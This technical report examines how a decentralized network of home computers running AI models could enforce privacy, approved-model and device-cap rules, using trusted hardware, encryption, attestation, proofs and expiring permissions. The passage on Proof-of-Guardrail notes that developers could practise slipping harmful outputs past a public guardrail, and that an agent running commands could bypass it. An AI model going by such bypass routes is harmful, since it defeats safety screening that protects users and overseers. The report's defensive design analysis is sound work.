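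The confidential virtual machine still has some value. It runs on Google's cloud, and AMD's memory encryption prevents Google's host machine from reading the coordinator's memory. But the virtual machine does not restrict Darkbloom's own software inside it. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to confidential virtual machines with GPUs, lists logging by the application itself among the things they do not prevent. Darkbloom says it records details such as the account, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but no prompts or answers. A customer who cannot check which software the coordinator runs has to take the company's word for this, so enforcement at the center of the network again depends on policy alone.

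If customers encrypted their requests directly to the device, the coordinator would see only an account name, the chosen model and encrypted data. But Darkbloom decrypts requests partly for billing, and a coordinator that couldn't read them would have to rely on the device's count of tokens. An owner who is paid by the token has a reason to overstate that count, so the network would need some other way to verify it.

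### TEEs on servers and in homes

Data centers can already run language models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel's SGX, an early TEE, isolates a single process, as Drean (2025) explains on the blog of Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI hosting. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines, which makes it easier to move existing software into a TEE.

Most AI computation happens on a GPU, a separate chip from the processor, so protecting the processor is not enough. The request also has to stay protected on its way to the GPU and while the GPU processes it. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, has a confidential mode for this. In a common setup, software in the processor's TEE decrypts the request, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it. The GPU then decrypts it in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

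Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, measured how much this slows a model down. They ran models of three sizes on an H100 attached to an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, with and without the protection:

- With 4 to 16 requests at a time, which they consider typical for online chat, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower.
- Under the same conditions, a model with 8 billion parameters ran about 4.6% slower.
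- A model with 32 billion parameters, given long inputs of around 8,000 tokens, took less than 1% longer to respond.

Checking the hardware added another 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU. Larger models spend more of their time computing on each piece of data, so encryption slows them proportionally less. Overheads rose considerably with 32 or more requests at a time.

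Customers of such a system still have to trust the companies that make the chips and their built-in software, here Nvidia and AMD. Biderman and colleagues wanted to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, but they ran their test on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using virtual-machine code that outsiders could not inspect. They acknowledge that the demonstration therefore also required trusting Azure.

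Most home devices have no equivalent. AMD sells SEV-SNP in its EPYC server processors but not in its Ryzen chips for home computers. Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 11th-generation Core chips, and it offers TDX in its Xeon server line. Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards lack the H100's confidential mode, so even a computer with an older SGX processor would expose a request when it reached the graphics card. Macs have the Secure Enclave, but outside developers cannot load a language model into it.

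Phones are a partial exception. Many have a small TEE for fingerprints and payment keys, although ordinary apps usually cannot run their own code there. Some newer Android phones also support protected virtual machines, which the phone's main operating system cannot read. These are closer to what a device network needs, but a phone's memory limits the size of the model it can run.

If the company behind the example network required a TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU, it would probably have to exclude almost all of its 50,000 home computers. It could send sensitive requests to rented servers and keep the home computers for work that nobody minds their owners seeing. That would respect Rule A, but paying for servers would reduce the network's cost advantage.

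### Homomorphic encryption

Cryptography can remove the need for trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a device compute on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything.

An old encryption method, RSA, shows the principle with small numbers. To encrypt a number, a customer cubes it, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A stranger's device multiplies the two encrypted numbers and again keeps the remainder:

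8 × 31 = 248, which leaves 17 when divided by 33

The customer decrypts 17 by raising it to a secret power, 7, and taking the remainder once more. The result is 8, which is 2 × 4. The device has carried out the multiplication without using the secret power. (Anyone could crack a code with numbers this small.)

RSA can only multiply in this way. A fully homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply, and these operations make up most of a language model's computation. Researchers generally use a scheme called CKKS for language models. It packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block and computes on all of them at once. Its results are approximate, which neural networks can usually tolerate.

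CKKS is slow for two reasons. It cannot directly calculate some of the functions in a language model, such as exponentials and division, so researchers replace them with long sums of powers that give nearly the same values. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted block's capacity for further calculation, and when that capacity runs low, the device has to restore it through a slow process called bootstrapping.

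In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, only the customer holds the decryption key, and the server never sees the prompt or anything calculated from it. The server does see the model, the length of the prompt and how long the computation takes. The guarantee depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called ring learning with errors, which nobody is known to have solved efficiently at the sizes these systems use.

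The encryption schemes also assume an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can. They don't stop a device's owner from running a different computation and returning a useless answer. A guarantee that the device ran the right program is a separate property, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls computational integrity.

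In 2026, several teams measured how long language models take to run on encrypted data. Fan and colleagues timed how long Llama-3-8B, a small open model, takes to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test with faster software, and also a test on a gaming graphics card. *Cachemir* (2026) gives the time the model needs to write each token of an answer. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters.

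| Work | Model | Hardware | Processing the prompt | Writing one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | Not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | Not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One RTX 4090 gaming card | 133.1 seconds | Not measured |
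| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Not given separately | 1.61 minutes |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 seconds | 544 seconds |

Without encryption, a gaming card processes a prompt of this length in well under a second. The result for the RTX 4090 is still striking because it shows that a card people have at home can do the encrypted work at all. Fan and colleagues' system needed 58.9 gibibytes of memory at its peak, far more than the card's 24 gigabytes. The system from You and colleagues got around the limit by moving data from the computer's main memory to the card as needed.

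Writing an answer is the bigger problem. At *Cachemir*'s speed, an encrypted answer of 100 tokens would take 161 minutes and cost about 5 cents, even at Salad's lowest rental price of $0.02 an hour. That is over 3,000 times what Darkbloom charges for 100 tokens from a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, at $0.165 per million output tokens.

Kanpak and Unat's figures are so high partly because their system chooses each token under encryption, which lets the customer send a prompt and go offline. A model needs each token before it can start on the next, so earlier systems required the customer's computer to take part at every step. At 544 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take over 16 hours, including the time to process the prompt, and the model is far too weak for most modern uses.

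Homomorphic encryption is quickly getting faster. Kanpak and Unat's optimizations reduced the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, and You and colleagues' software, two months after Fan and colleagues', took about a quarter as long on the same type of GPU. But even with another tenfold improvement on *Cachemir*, a customer would still wait almost 10 seconds for each token. Homomorphic encryption might suit a short, very sensitive task, such as sorting a medical note into one of five categories, before it suits conversation.

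### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits a request among several machines so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a customer wants two devices to add 7 and 5, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The customer picks a random number, 63, and splits 7 into 63 and 44, since 63 + 44 = 107 and the last two digits are 07. The customer splits 5 into 20 and 85 in the same way.

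The first device receives 63 and 20 and adds them to get 83. The second receives 44 and 85, adds them to get 129, and drops the hundreds to leave 29. The customer adds the two results, 83 + 29 = 112, and drops the hundreds to get 12. Each device sees only random-looking numbers, which by themselves reveal nothing about 7 or 5.

Each device can do its part of an addition alone, but the devices must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or calculate one of a model's more complicated functions. A language model requires these exchanges many times for every token. Fan and colleagues, who favor homomorphic encryption, identify the traffic and constant interaction as the main drawbacks of this joint computation.

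Home internet connections make the problem worse. If a protocol needed 1,000 exchanges per token and each took 30 milliseconds, the devices would spend 30 seconds per token just waiting for messages. Servers in the same building can exchange messages in a fraction of a millisecond, so speeds measured there are a poor guide to speeds across a network of homes.

Some systems reduce the work by changing the model. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes one, SPRINT, that requires developers to fine-tune a model, or train it further, before anyone can use it this way. *OpenPcc* calls TEEs "a far more practical path". The paper presents its own TEE-based system, so its comparison is not independent, but the timings for homomorphic encryption support this conclusion.

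Most of these protocols also assume that the machines do not collude. Two owners who combine their pieces can read the whole request. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 owners in the example network secretly cooperate. If the coordinator sent each whole request to one random device, they could read 1 in 100. If it split each request between two random devices, both would belong to the group about once in 10,000 requests:

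(500 ÷ 50,000) × (499 ÷ 49,999) ≈ 0.0001

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the machines being chosen at random. A dishonest coordinator could send both halves to machines it controls and read everything. The customer can avoid this by acting as one of the two parties, but the customer's computer must then stay online and do its share of the work.

### What isolation does for Rules A, B and C

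Isolation is meant to enforce Rule A, under which only the customer can read a request. A design like Darkbloom's would stop owners who are merely curious and hinder determined ones, but the company could still read requests on its coordinator. A TEE on each device, with customers encrypting directly to it, would shut out both the owners' software and the coordinator, though few home computers have the hardware. Homomorphic encryption works on ordinary hardware and requires no trust in a chip manufacturer, but it is far too slow for most requests.

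Isolation alone does not help enforce Rule B, which allows only approved models. A TEE hides whatever runs inside it, so it would protect a banned model just as well as an approved one. Homomorphic encryption does not help either, because the owner's device holds the model unencrypted and the owner can replace it.

Isolation doesn't help enforce Rule C, the cap of 1,000 devices per customer, either. The customer who runs 2,700 computers through three accounts could do so just as easily if every computer had a perfect TEE. The coordinator can count devices per account because it assigns the jobs, but it doesn't need isolation to count them.

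Isolation can make some limits harder to enforce. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists among the advantages of TEEs that neither the provider nor a subpoena can get at users' queries. If the company behind the example network also banned malicious software, the same protection would prevent its staff from checking customers' requests for it.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the conclusion some people draw from this, that privacy and the prevention of misuse are incompatible. It also rejects treating TEEs as "a panacea for all trust problems". Software inside a TEE could check a request or a model against a rule without showing the request to anyone. But customers and the coordinator would first need to know that the device is running that software.

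## Proving which software a distant device is running

An owner who alters a device's software can also alter what the device reports, so remote attestation relies on hardware that the owner cannot easily reprogram. This hardware records what the device loads as it starts and signs the record on request.

### Measuring software as it loads

A computer starts in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads ordinary programs. *RFC 9334*, the internet standards community's general design for remote attestation, describes a chain in which each stage measures the next before starting it. A measurement is a hash of the software about to run.

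If software measured itself, an altered version could report the hash of the original. When the previous stage does the measuring, it records the altered version's hash before that version runs. No earlier stage exists to measure the program in permanent memory, so everyone has to trust that program without a measurement, which makes it part of the root of trust.

The measurements go into a protected register. Many business computers have one in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, and the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in server processors have similar registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only add a measurement to what the register already holds, using the formula that Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, gives for TPMs:

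new = Hash(old || measurement)

The two bars mean that the computer joins the values end to end before hashing them.

A toy hash makes the chain easy to follow by hand. Read the joined digits as one number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Suppose a device in the example network starts with 000 in its register and loads three files:

| File | Measurement | Joined values | New register value |
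|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 000412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 275 | 412275 | 514 |
| Network's program | 638 | 514638 | 186 |

Suppose the owner alters the kernel so that it can read other programs' memory, which changes the kernel's measurement to 903. The register then goes from 412 to 145 and ends at 076 instead of 186, although the bootloader and the network's program are unchanged. The final value also depends on the loading order, so if the device loaded the original program before the original kernel, the register would end at 912.

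An owner with the altered kernel could easily cheat the toy hash by finding a version of the network's program with a measurement of 748, which would bring the register back to 186. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### From a measurement to a decryption key

Somebody has to check the signed record and act on the result. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, this verifier can be an existing service, such as Google's or Intel's, or one that a company builds itself. If the computers in the example network had suitable TEEs, the exchange would go like this:

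1. The verifier sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The device's hardware signs a statement containing the register value, the nonce and a public key that the software has just created inside the TEE.
3. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the register holds the reference value, meaning the value that approved software should produce.
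4. If everything matches, a key service encrypts a decryption key with the device's new public key and sends it.
5. The device uses the decryption key to unlock a model or a customer's data.

The nonce stops an owner from recording an honest attestation and replaying it after altering the software. The owner could still forward the verifier's challenge to an honest machine and pass its answer back. But the answer contains the honest machine's public key, so the owner would receive a decryption key that only the honest machine can unlock.

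Customers can use the same public key to encrypt their requests. If they check the attestation themselves, a dishonest coordinator cannot substitute its own key.

Attestation can enforce a limit when a device must pass the check to receive the key that decrypts its software. If the check only reported a failure, the device could keep running, but it can't run encrypted software without the key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted AI model and releases the key only to devices that pass, so that the people who bought the devices cannot copy the model.

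### Manifold Labs' network of anonymous machines

Manifold Labs uses this method on Targon, a network that rents out computers belonging to anonymous, unvetted owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026), a joint paper with Intel, describes the design. For confidential AI work, the design requires servers with recent Intel Xeon processors and Nvidia data-center GPUs, so it deals with untrusted owners but does not help with ordinary home computers.

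An owner who wants to join asks Targon for a virtual machine. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu Linux system, encrypts the copy's disk with a random key, and calculates the measurement that the virtual machine should produce when it starts. Targon stores the key and the expected measurement with a key broker. The owner then downloads and starts the encrypted virtual machine.

Before the disk is readable, a small program has the processor sign a measurement of the firmware, the kernel and the early startup files, then sends the signed measurement to the broker. Intel's attestation service checks the signature. If the measurement matches, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. If the owner has changed the kernel, the disk stays unreadable.

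The broker also ties each virtual machine to the internet address it first passed from, making it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. If the address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the owner must request another. Many home connections change address from time to time, so a network of home devices would need a less strict rule.

Each machine repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes with a new nonce. The attestation includes a report, signed by Nvidia's hardware, that the machine's GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. The virtual machine puts this report inside the statement that the Intel processor signs, which binds the two together. If a machine fails attestation, Targon stops sending it jobs and moves its work elsewhere.

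These repeated checks can miss changes made after startup, because the measurement describes only how the virtual machine started. If an intruder exploits a bug in a running program an hour later, the measurement stays the same and the next check can still pass. Customers' jobs also arrive after startup, so the measurement does not identify which model a customer is running.

Customers have to trust Manifold as well as Intel and Nvidia, because Manifold builds the virtual machines, generates the disk keys and decides which measurements to expect. Patidar and colleagues leave independent verification by customers to future work. For now, customers have to trust Manifold's report of the check instead of the machine owner's word.

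The paper says that the platform is in production and that confidential computing has a "small performance overhead". It doesn't report speed tests, the number of machines or how often machines fail attestation, so it is evidence that somebody has built the design but little evidence of how well it works.

### Knowing what the measurement should be

Targon can predict each measurement because it builds the whole virtual machine. The company behind the example network would find it much harder to predict measurements for 50,000 home computers running their owners' operating systems.

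Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives a sum for one hardware model with several approved versions of each component:

3 firmware versions × 2 bootloaders × 4 kernels × 3 startup file sets = 72 valid combinations

Five hardware models make 360 combinations, and different startup settings add many more. Any update completely changes the value in the affected register. Some computers load components in a different order from one start to the next, which changes the final value even though all the software is legitimate.

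No public database of correct values exists, and most manufacturers do not publish their own. Nvidia does publish values for each software and firmware release of its systems, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*, but only for the registers whose values are the same from machine to machine.

Large verifiers usually avoid this problem by using an event log, which lists every measurement in the order the computer made it. In the toy example, the log would be 412, 275, 638. The verifier repeats the calculation, gets 186 and compares it with the value the hardware signed. If the owner of the altered kernel submits this clean log, the calculation still gives 186, which doesn't match the 076 that the hardware signed. When the values do match, the verifier can judge each entry separately, so a firmware update changes one entry instead of making the whole result unrecognizable.

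The verifier still needs to know what each hash represents. The descriptions in the log are not part of the hash calculation, so an owner can edit them without changing the signed value. Some manufacturers also use undocumented formats.

Another method is to accept any set of measurements that a trusted person has signed. This works well with updates, but whoever holds the signing key can approve altered software for every device in the network. In the example network, the team that already signs releases would probably hold this key.

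### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid attestation shows that particular software was loaded on hardware holding a particular key that the manufacturer has vouched for. This is useful, but people might take it to prove much more than it does.

Attestation does not show that the software is good. A program that posts every customer's request on a public website can pass attestation if somebody puts its hash on the approved list. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help to assess grant applications, but states that "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

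Attestation does not show that the software stayed unaltered while running, as the Targon design illustrates. It also does not show that the hardware is physically intact, and an owner who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge attestations.

Developers of AI agents often say that a guardrail, a program that screens requests and answers, is switched on, but users cannot see whether it is. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how much attestation can add to such safety claims in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an open-source guardrail and an agent inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The TEE signed the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer, so a user could confirm that this guardrail had handled this exchange.

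In simulations, verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered attestation and all 100 with an altered answer. The agent and the guardrail ran 25% to 38% slower inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) than outside it, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could have run the agent, mainly because the TEE has to keep everything in memory.

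Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their tests, so a genuine proof could accompany any of the 46% it missed. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practice getting harmful answers past it.

The agent loads after the measurement, which keeps the developer's instructions private. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest letting developers add only text instructions, which the TEE cannot run as a program. In these tests, the AI models behind the agent and Llama Guard ran on outside services, so the attestation covered the code that called the models but not the models themselves.

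### How much can fall outside the measurement

Venice, an AI service, offers a mode that keeps customers' prompts encrypted until they reach a trusted execution environment (TEE). Bednar examined what the mode's attestations cover in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. He wrote one of the programs customers can use to connect to this mode, so he knows the system well and has some interest in its success.

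A prompt first reaches a gateway, a TEE that another company, Phala, operates. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it over a new encrypted connection to a router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. Customers check the gateway's attestation and rely on the gateway to check the next machine. This can work, because customers can inspect the gateway's code and see what it does when a check fails. Bednar found several gaps:

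- The gateway builds its program each time it starts, using a store of saved files, instead of running one fixed file with a known hash.
- An administrator's key for remote login may be present inside the TEE, and the attestation does not reveal whether it is.
- The measured settings permit public logs, as well as error logs that could contain fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway checks the next machine and records the result, but on Venice's route a failed check does not stop the request.
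- The software that runs the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that define it), fall outside the measured claims.

The gap in model weights matters most for a rule like Rule B, which allows only approved models. A customer could pay for a large model and receive an answer from a smaller one, and every signature would still be valid. By contrast, attestation worked for the logging settings, since it let Bednar discover that the approved configuration could leak data.

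Bednar does not report that anyone read customers' prompts, and he still considers the arrangement much better evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs. He also cites a public dashboard by Andrew Miller that tests about twenty such services every day, and a separate report on Venice, from the same project, that reached similar conclusions. "Attested" can evidently describe anything from a whole service to one machine near the point where requests enter, so a customer needs to know which files the measurement covers.

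### Cryptographic proofs of the result

Customers can also check a device's computation without relying on trusted hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that prevents anyone from swapping them later. The device then returns its answer with a cryptographic proof that the model with those weights produced it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a customer verify such a sum without adding up all its terms. For example, a device might claim that the four values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, with x and y each set to 0 or 1, add up to 11.

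1. The device adds the versions for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 5x + 3. The customer tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The customer picks a random number for x, say 7. The device's formula gives 38. The device now sends f with x fixed at 7, which is 14 + 10y. The customer checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 14 + 24 = 38.
3. The customer picks a random number for y, say 4. The device's formula gives 54, and the customer confirms that f(7, 4) is also 54.

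If the device had reported a total of 12, it would have had to start with a false formula, such as 6x + 3. That gives 45 at x = 7, while the true formula gives 38. The device would then have to send more false formulas to hide the difference, and the final check would expose it unless one of the customer's random numbers happened to be a value at which a false formula and the true one agree. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this practically never happens.

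The method saves no work on a sum of four terms, but each round halves the problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The device has much more work to do. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives some of the most recent figures for the time and money that proofs require. On one workstation GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Across the models and lengths Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $15.60 per million tokens. That is nearly 100 times what Darkbloom charges for output from a model of similar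 size.

This is still a large improvement on the overhead of roughly 10,000 times that Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm, estimated for such proofs earlier the same year. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to prove 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, though they note that it comes from a blog post without peer review. Sable's result works out to about 44 tokens a second.

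Sable has other drawbacks. The proof takes up 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core needs 19 seconds to check it. Solberg had to convert the model to whole numbers to make the arithmetic exact, and the converted model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. The prover used up to 188 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer has.

Sable does not keep the weights secret, although this type of proof is commonly called a "zero-knowledge proof". Solberg calculates that the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system does hide the weights and has a much smaller proof, but by default each proof checks only one token.

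### Repeating the job

A simpler check is to give the same job to two devices and compare their answers. This roughly doubles the computation, and it works only if devices that run the job correctly always give the same answer. Ordinary AI software does not guarantee that, because computers round decimals and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Different graphics cards add numbers in different orders. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

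Developers can force the software to give identical results. Delphi Digital puts the slowdown at under 2%, not counting the computation needed to run the job a second time. A network can avoid most of that extra computation by repeating a job only when somebody disputes the answer. In one version, the device's owner puts down a deposit and anyone may challenge the result within a set period. The two sides then compare their calculations at the halfway point, keep the half where they disagree, and repeat until one step remains for a referee to run. A calculation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds.

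This works only if someone honest has the model and checks. If checking costs more than a successful challenge earns, people may stop checking, and a dishonest owner may notice. Sending every job to two devices avoids that problem but fails if the two owners collude.

### Spot checks and statistical fingerprints

Spot checks cost less because they cover only part of the work. Volunteer computing projects used them long before today's AI networks, by mixing in tasks with answers they already knew. Suppose the company behind the example network secretly repeats 1% of jobs on its own servers. An owner who handles 300 jobs a month and uses a cheaper model for all of them has about a 95% chance of being caught that month:

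1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Spot checks have less than a 10% chance of catching an owner who cheats on only 10 jobs. They therefore work better against an owner who cheats all the time to save electricity than against one who wants to falsify a single important answer. They also work only if the company can recognize a wrong answer and owners cannot tell which jobs it will repeat.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to parts of a single calculation. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a model into blocks of layers and has the provider send the customer hashes of the values that pass between blocks. The customer later picks some blocks, and the system recalculates only those. If a provider falsified one block out of 32 and the customer checked 4 at random, the chance of detection would be 12.5%, rising to about 93% after 20 such audits with one false block each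 time. AFTUNE is designed for secret models, so it does the recalculation inside a TEE. With an open model, customers could do it themselves.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the values along a sampled path through the model. It reports that committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof takes 12.44 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, proves the entire calculation and needed 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. The sampling method is faster mostly because it checks far less of the calculation.

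A statistical fingerprint is another test that takes little compute. The device returns a compact record of some intermediate values or of the probabilities it gave to each token, and a verifier with the same model checks whether they are consistent with that model. Small rounding differences do not matter, but a close imitation of the model may pass. Dolphin, a network that uses gaming GPUs, instead samples the weights in a device's memory and compares them with the approved model's. Dolphin puts the overhead at about 0.1%, according to Delphi Digital, which points out that this method verifies which model is loaded but not which one produced the answer.

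| Check | What it can establish | Reported or estimated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of a whole reply (Solberg) | A committed model produced this exact reply | 41 to 50 times the inference | Price, proof size and a converted model |
| Two devices for every job | Both devices gave the same answer | About twice the inference | Owners who cooperate |
| Repeating disputed jobs only | Nobody successfully challenged the answer | Under 2% when nobody objects | Nobody may bother to check |
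| Secretly repeating 1% of jobs | Frequent cheating is unlikely | About 1% extra computing | Rare, targeted cheating |
| Sampling weights in memory (Dolphin) | The approved model is loaded | About 0.1%, by the developer's figure | Another model may write the answer |

### Correct results do not make a request private

None of these checks hides a customer's request from the device's owner. A zero-knowledge proof lets the party that did the work keep some of its data, such as a model's weights, secret from the party checking the work. In a device network, the owner's machine does the work, and it needs the customer's request in readable form to run the model and build the proof.

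Sending a job to two devices makes Rule A harder to keep. If 500 owners in the example network secretly cooperate, the chance that at least one of them receives a given request rises from 1% to about 2%.

Splitting a model across several machines, as Far Labs does, protects users' prompts less than it appears to. Each machine receives only intermediate values, but Delphi Digital cites research that reconstructed prompts from such values with over 90% accuracy.

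A customer can also check an attestation before sending anything and withhold the request if the check fails. A proof or spot check comes after the device has received the request, which is too late to protect the request's contents.

For Rule B, a proof can show that an approved model produced the answer a customer received, but it shows nothing about the device's other work. The owner could also use the device to run a banned model for someone who does not ask for a proof.

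## Turning a limit on use into something the device enforces

A device enforces a limit when it blocks the forbidden act whether or not anybody is watching. Isolation and attestation alone do not do this. A home computer could hide every request from its owner, prove which software it had loaded, and still run jobs for a customer who was already using 5,000 other computers.

To block prohibited uses, designers set up the device so that a job can't start without something people can get only by meeting the rule, usually a decryption key or a signed permission.

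### Rules written as programs

Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, describe a general design for such limits. They call it policy-as-code, which means that people write a rule as a program that a computer can run and test. In one of their examples, a hospital lets a researcher download a dataset only if designated people have signed and the researcher has paid a fee:

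1. The researcher collects the signatures and a payment receipt.
2. A policy engine, the service that runs the rule, checks that the right people signed, that the amount is correct, and that the signatures and the receipt name the same researcher.
3. The policy engine issues a permission for this researcher to download this dataset.
4. A guardian, the software that controls access to the dataset, checks where the permission came from and allows the download.

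The guardian doesn't need to contain the rule, so if the hospital raises its fee, it changes only the program in the policy engine. The company behind the example network could likewise change a cap in one place instead of updating 50,000 computers.

Kassem and colleagues wrote the blueprint with data marketplaces and medical research in mind, where the guardian runs on an institution's own systems. They present a design without test results.

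### Rule B as a signed list

To Rule B's list of approved model hashes, the company adds a version number and an expiry date, then signs the whole list. Before running a model, the standard software on each device goes through five steps:

1. It checks the signature on the list.
2. It rejects a list with a lower version number than one it has already accepted.
3. It rejects a list that has expired.
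4. It hashes the model file and looks for the result on the list.
5. It loads the model only if it finds a match.

The version number and expiry date matter when the company withdraws a model. Suppose it approves a model in May and removes it in June, after learning that the model is good at writing malicious software. The May list still has a valid signature, so without further checks an owner could reinstall that list. The version number prevents this on a device that has already accepted the June list, and the expiry date stops a device that never received the June list from using the May one indefinitely. If each list lasts a week, a withdrawn model can keep running on such a device for up to a week.

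Home computers often run compressed versions of models, which need less memory. Each version has its own hash, so the company would have to approve each one separately. A safety filter is often a separate program, so an approved model would still match the list if somebody removed its filter. The list should therefore specify permitted combinations of model, filter and settings.

To stop one person from adding a dangerous model alone, the software can require signatures from two people on different teams before it accepts a new list.

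These checks work well against customers, who cannot change the software on other people's computers. They stop a device's owner only if, before receiving a request, the device must prove through attestation that its software still contains the checks. Few home computers have suitable hardware for attestation. Rule B covers only jobs that come through the network, so it does not limit what owners run for themselves.

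### Permissions that expire

If the company finds a device with altered software and sends it a message to stop, the owner can block the message, because the owner controls the device's internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for AI chips that enforce rules, concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. An owner who blocks the company's messages also blocks the renewal, so the permission expires.

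In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that each permission could also state the oldest software version it accepts. A device with outdated rules then stops working until its owner installs the update.

The device needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Petrie and Aarne propose either a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles, but they note that with a counter, an owner could save up cycles by leaving the chip idle. Owners of ordinary home computers can set the clock to any time. The coordinator should therefore keep its own record of when permissions expire and stop sending jobs to devices that have not renewed them.

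### Counting devices for Rule C

A device can count the jobs it runs, but not how many other devices are working for the same customer. If a customer uses 1,500 computers, each one has information only about that customer and the jobs it runs itself.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way for chips in a data center to solve a similar problem. Whenever a chip sends data to another, it also sends a record of the computation behind that data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add its own 2,000 to B's total of 3,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. To avoid this double counting, the record lists each chip's operations separately.

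This works for training because the chips have to exchange data. A customer's 1,500 separate inference jobs exchange nothing, so the records would never meet. Rule C needs a shared counter, a service that every device contacts:

1. Before starting a job, the device tells the counter which customer account the job belongs to.
2. The counter looks up how many unexpired permissions that account already has.
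3. If there are fewer than 1,000, the counter signs a permission that names the device and the account and lasts ten minutes.
4. The device works for that customer until the permission expires, then asks for another if it has more to do.
5. Once the account has 1,000 unexpired permissions, the counter refuses to issue more unless two of the three reviewers have approved a higher number.

The counter has to include each permission until it expires, even if the device reports that the job is finished, because an altered device could send that report and keep working. It also has to handle requests for the same account one at a time. If two requests arrived together when the account had 999 permissions and the counter approved both, the customer would have 1,001 devices.

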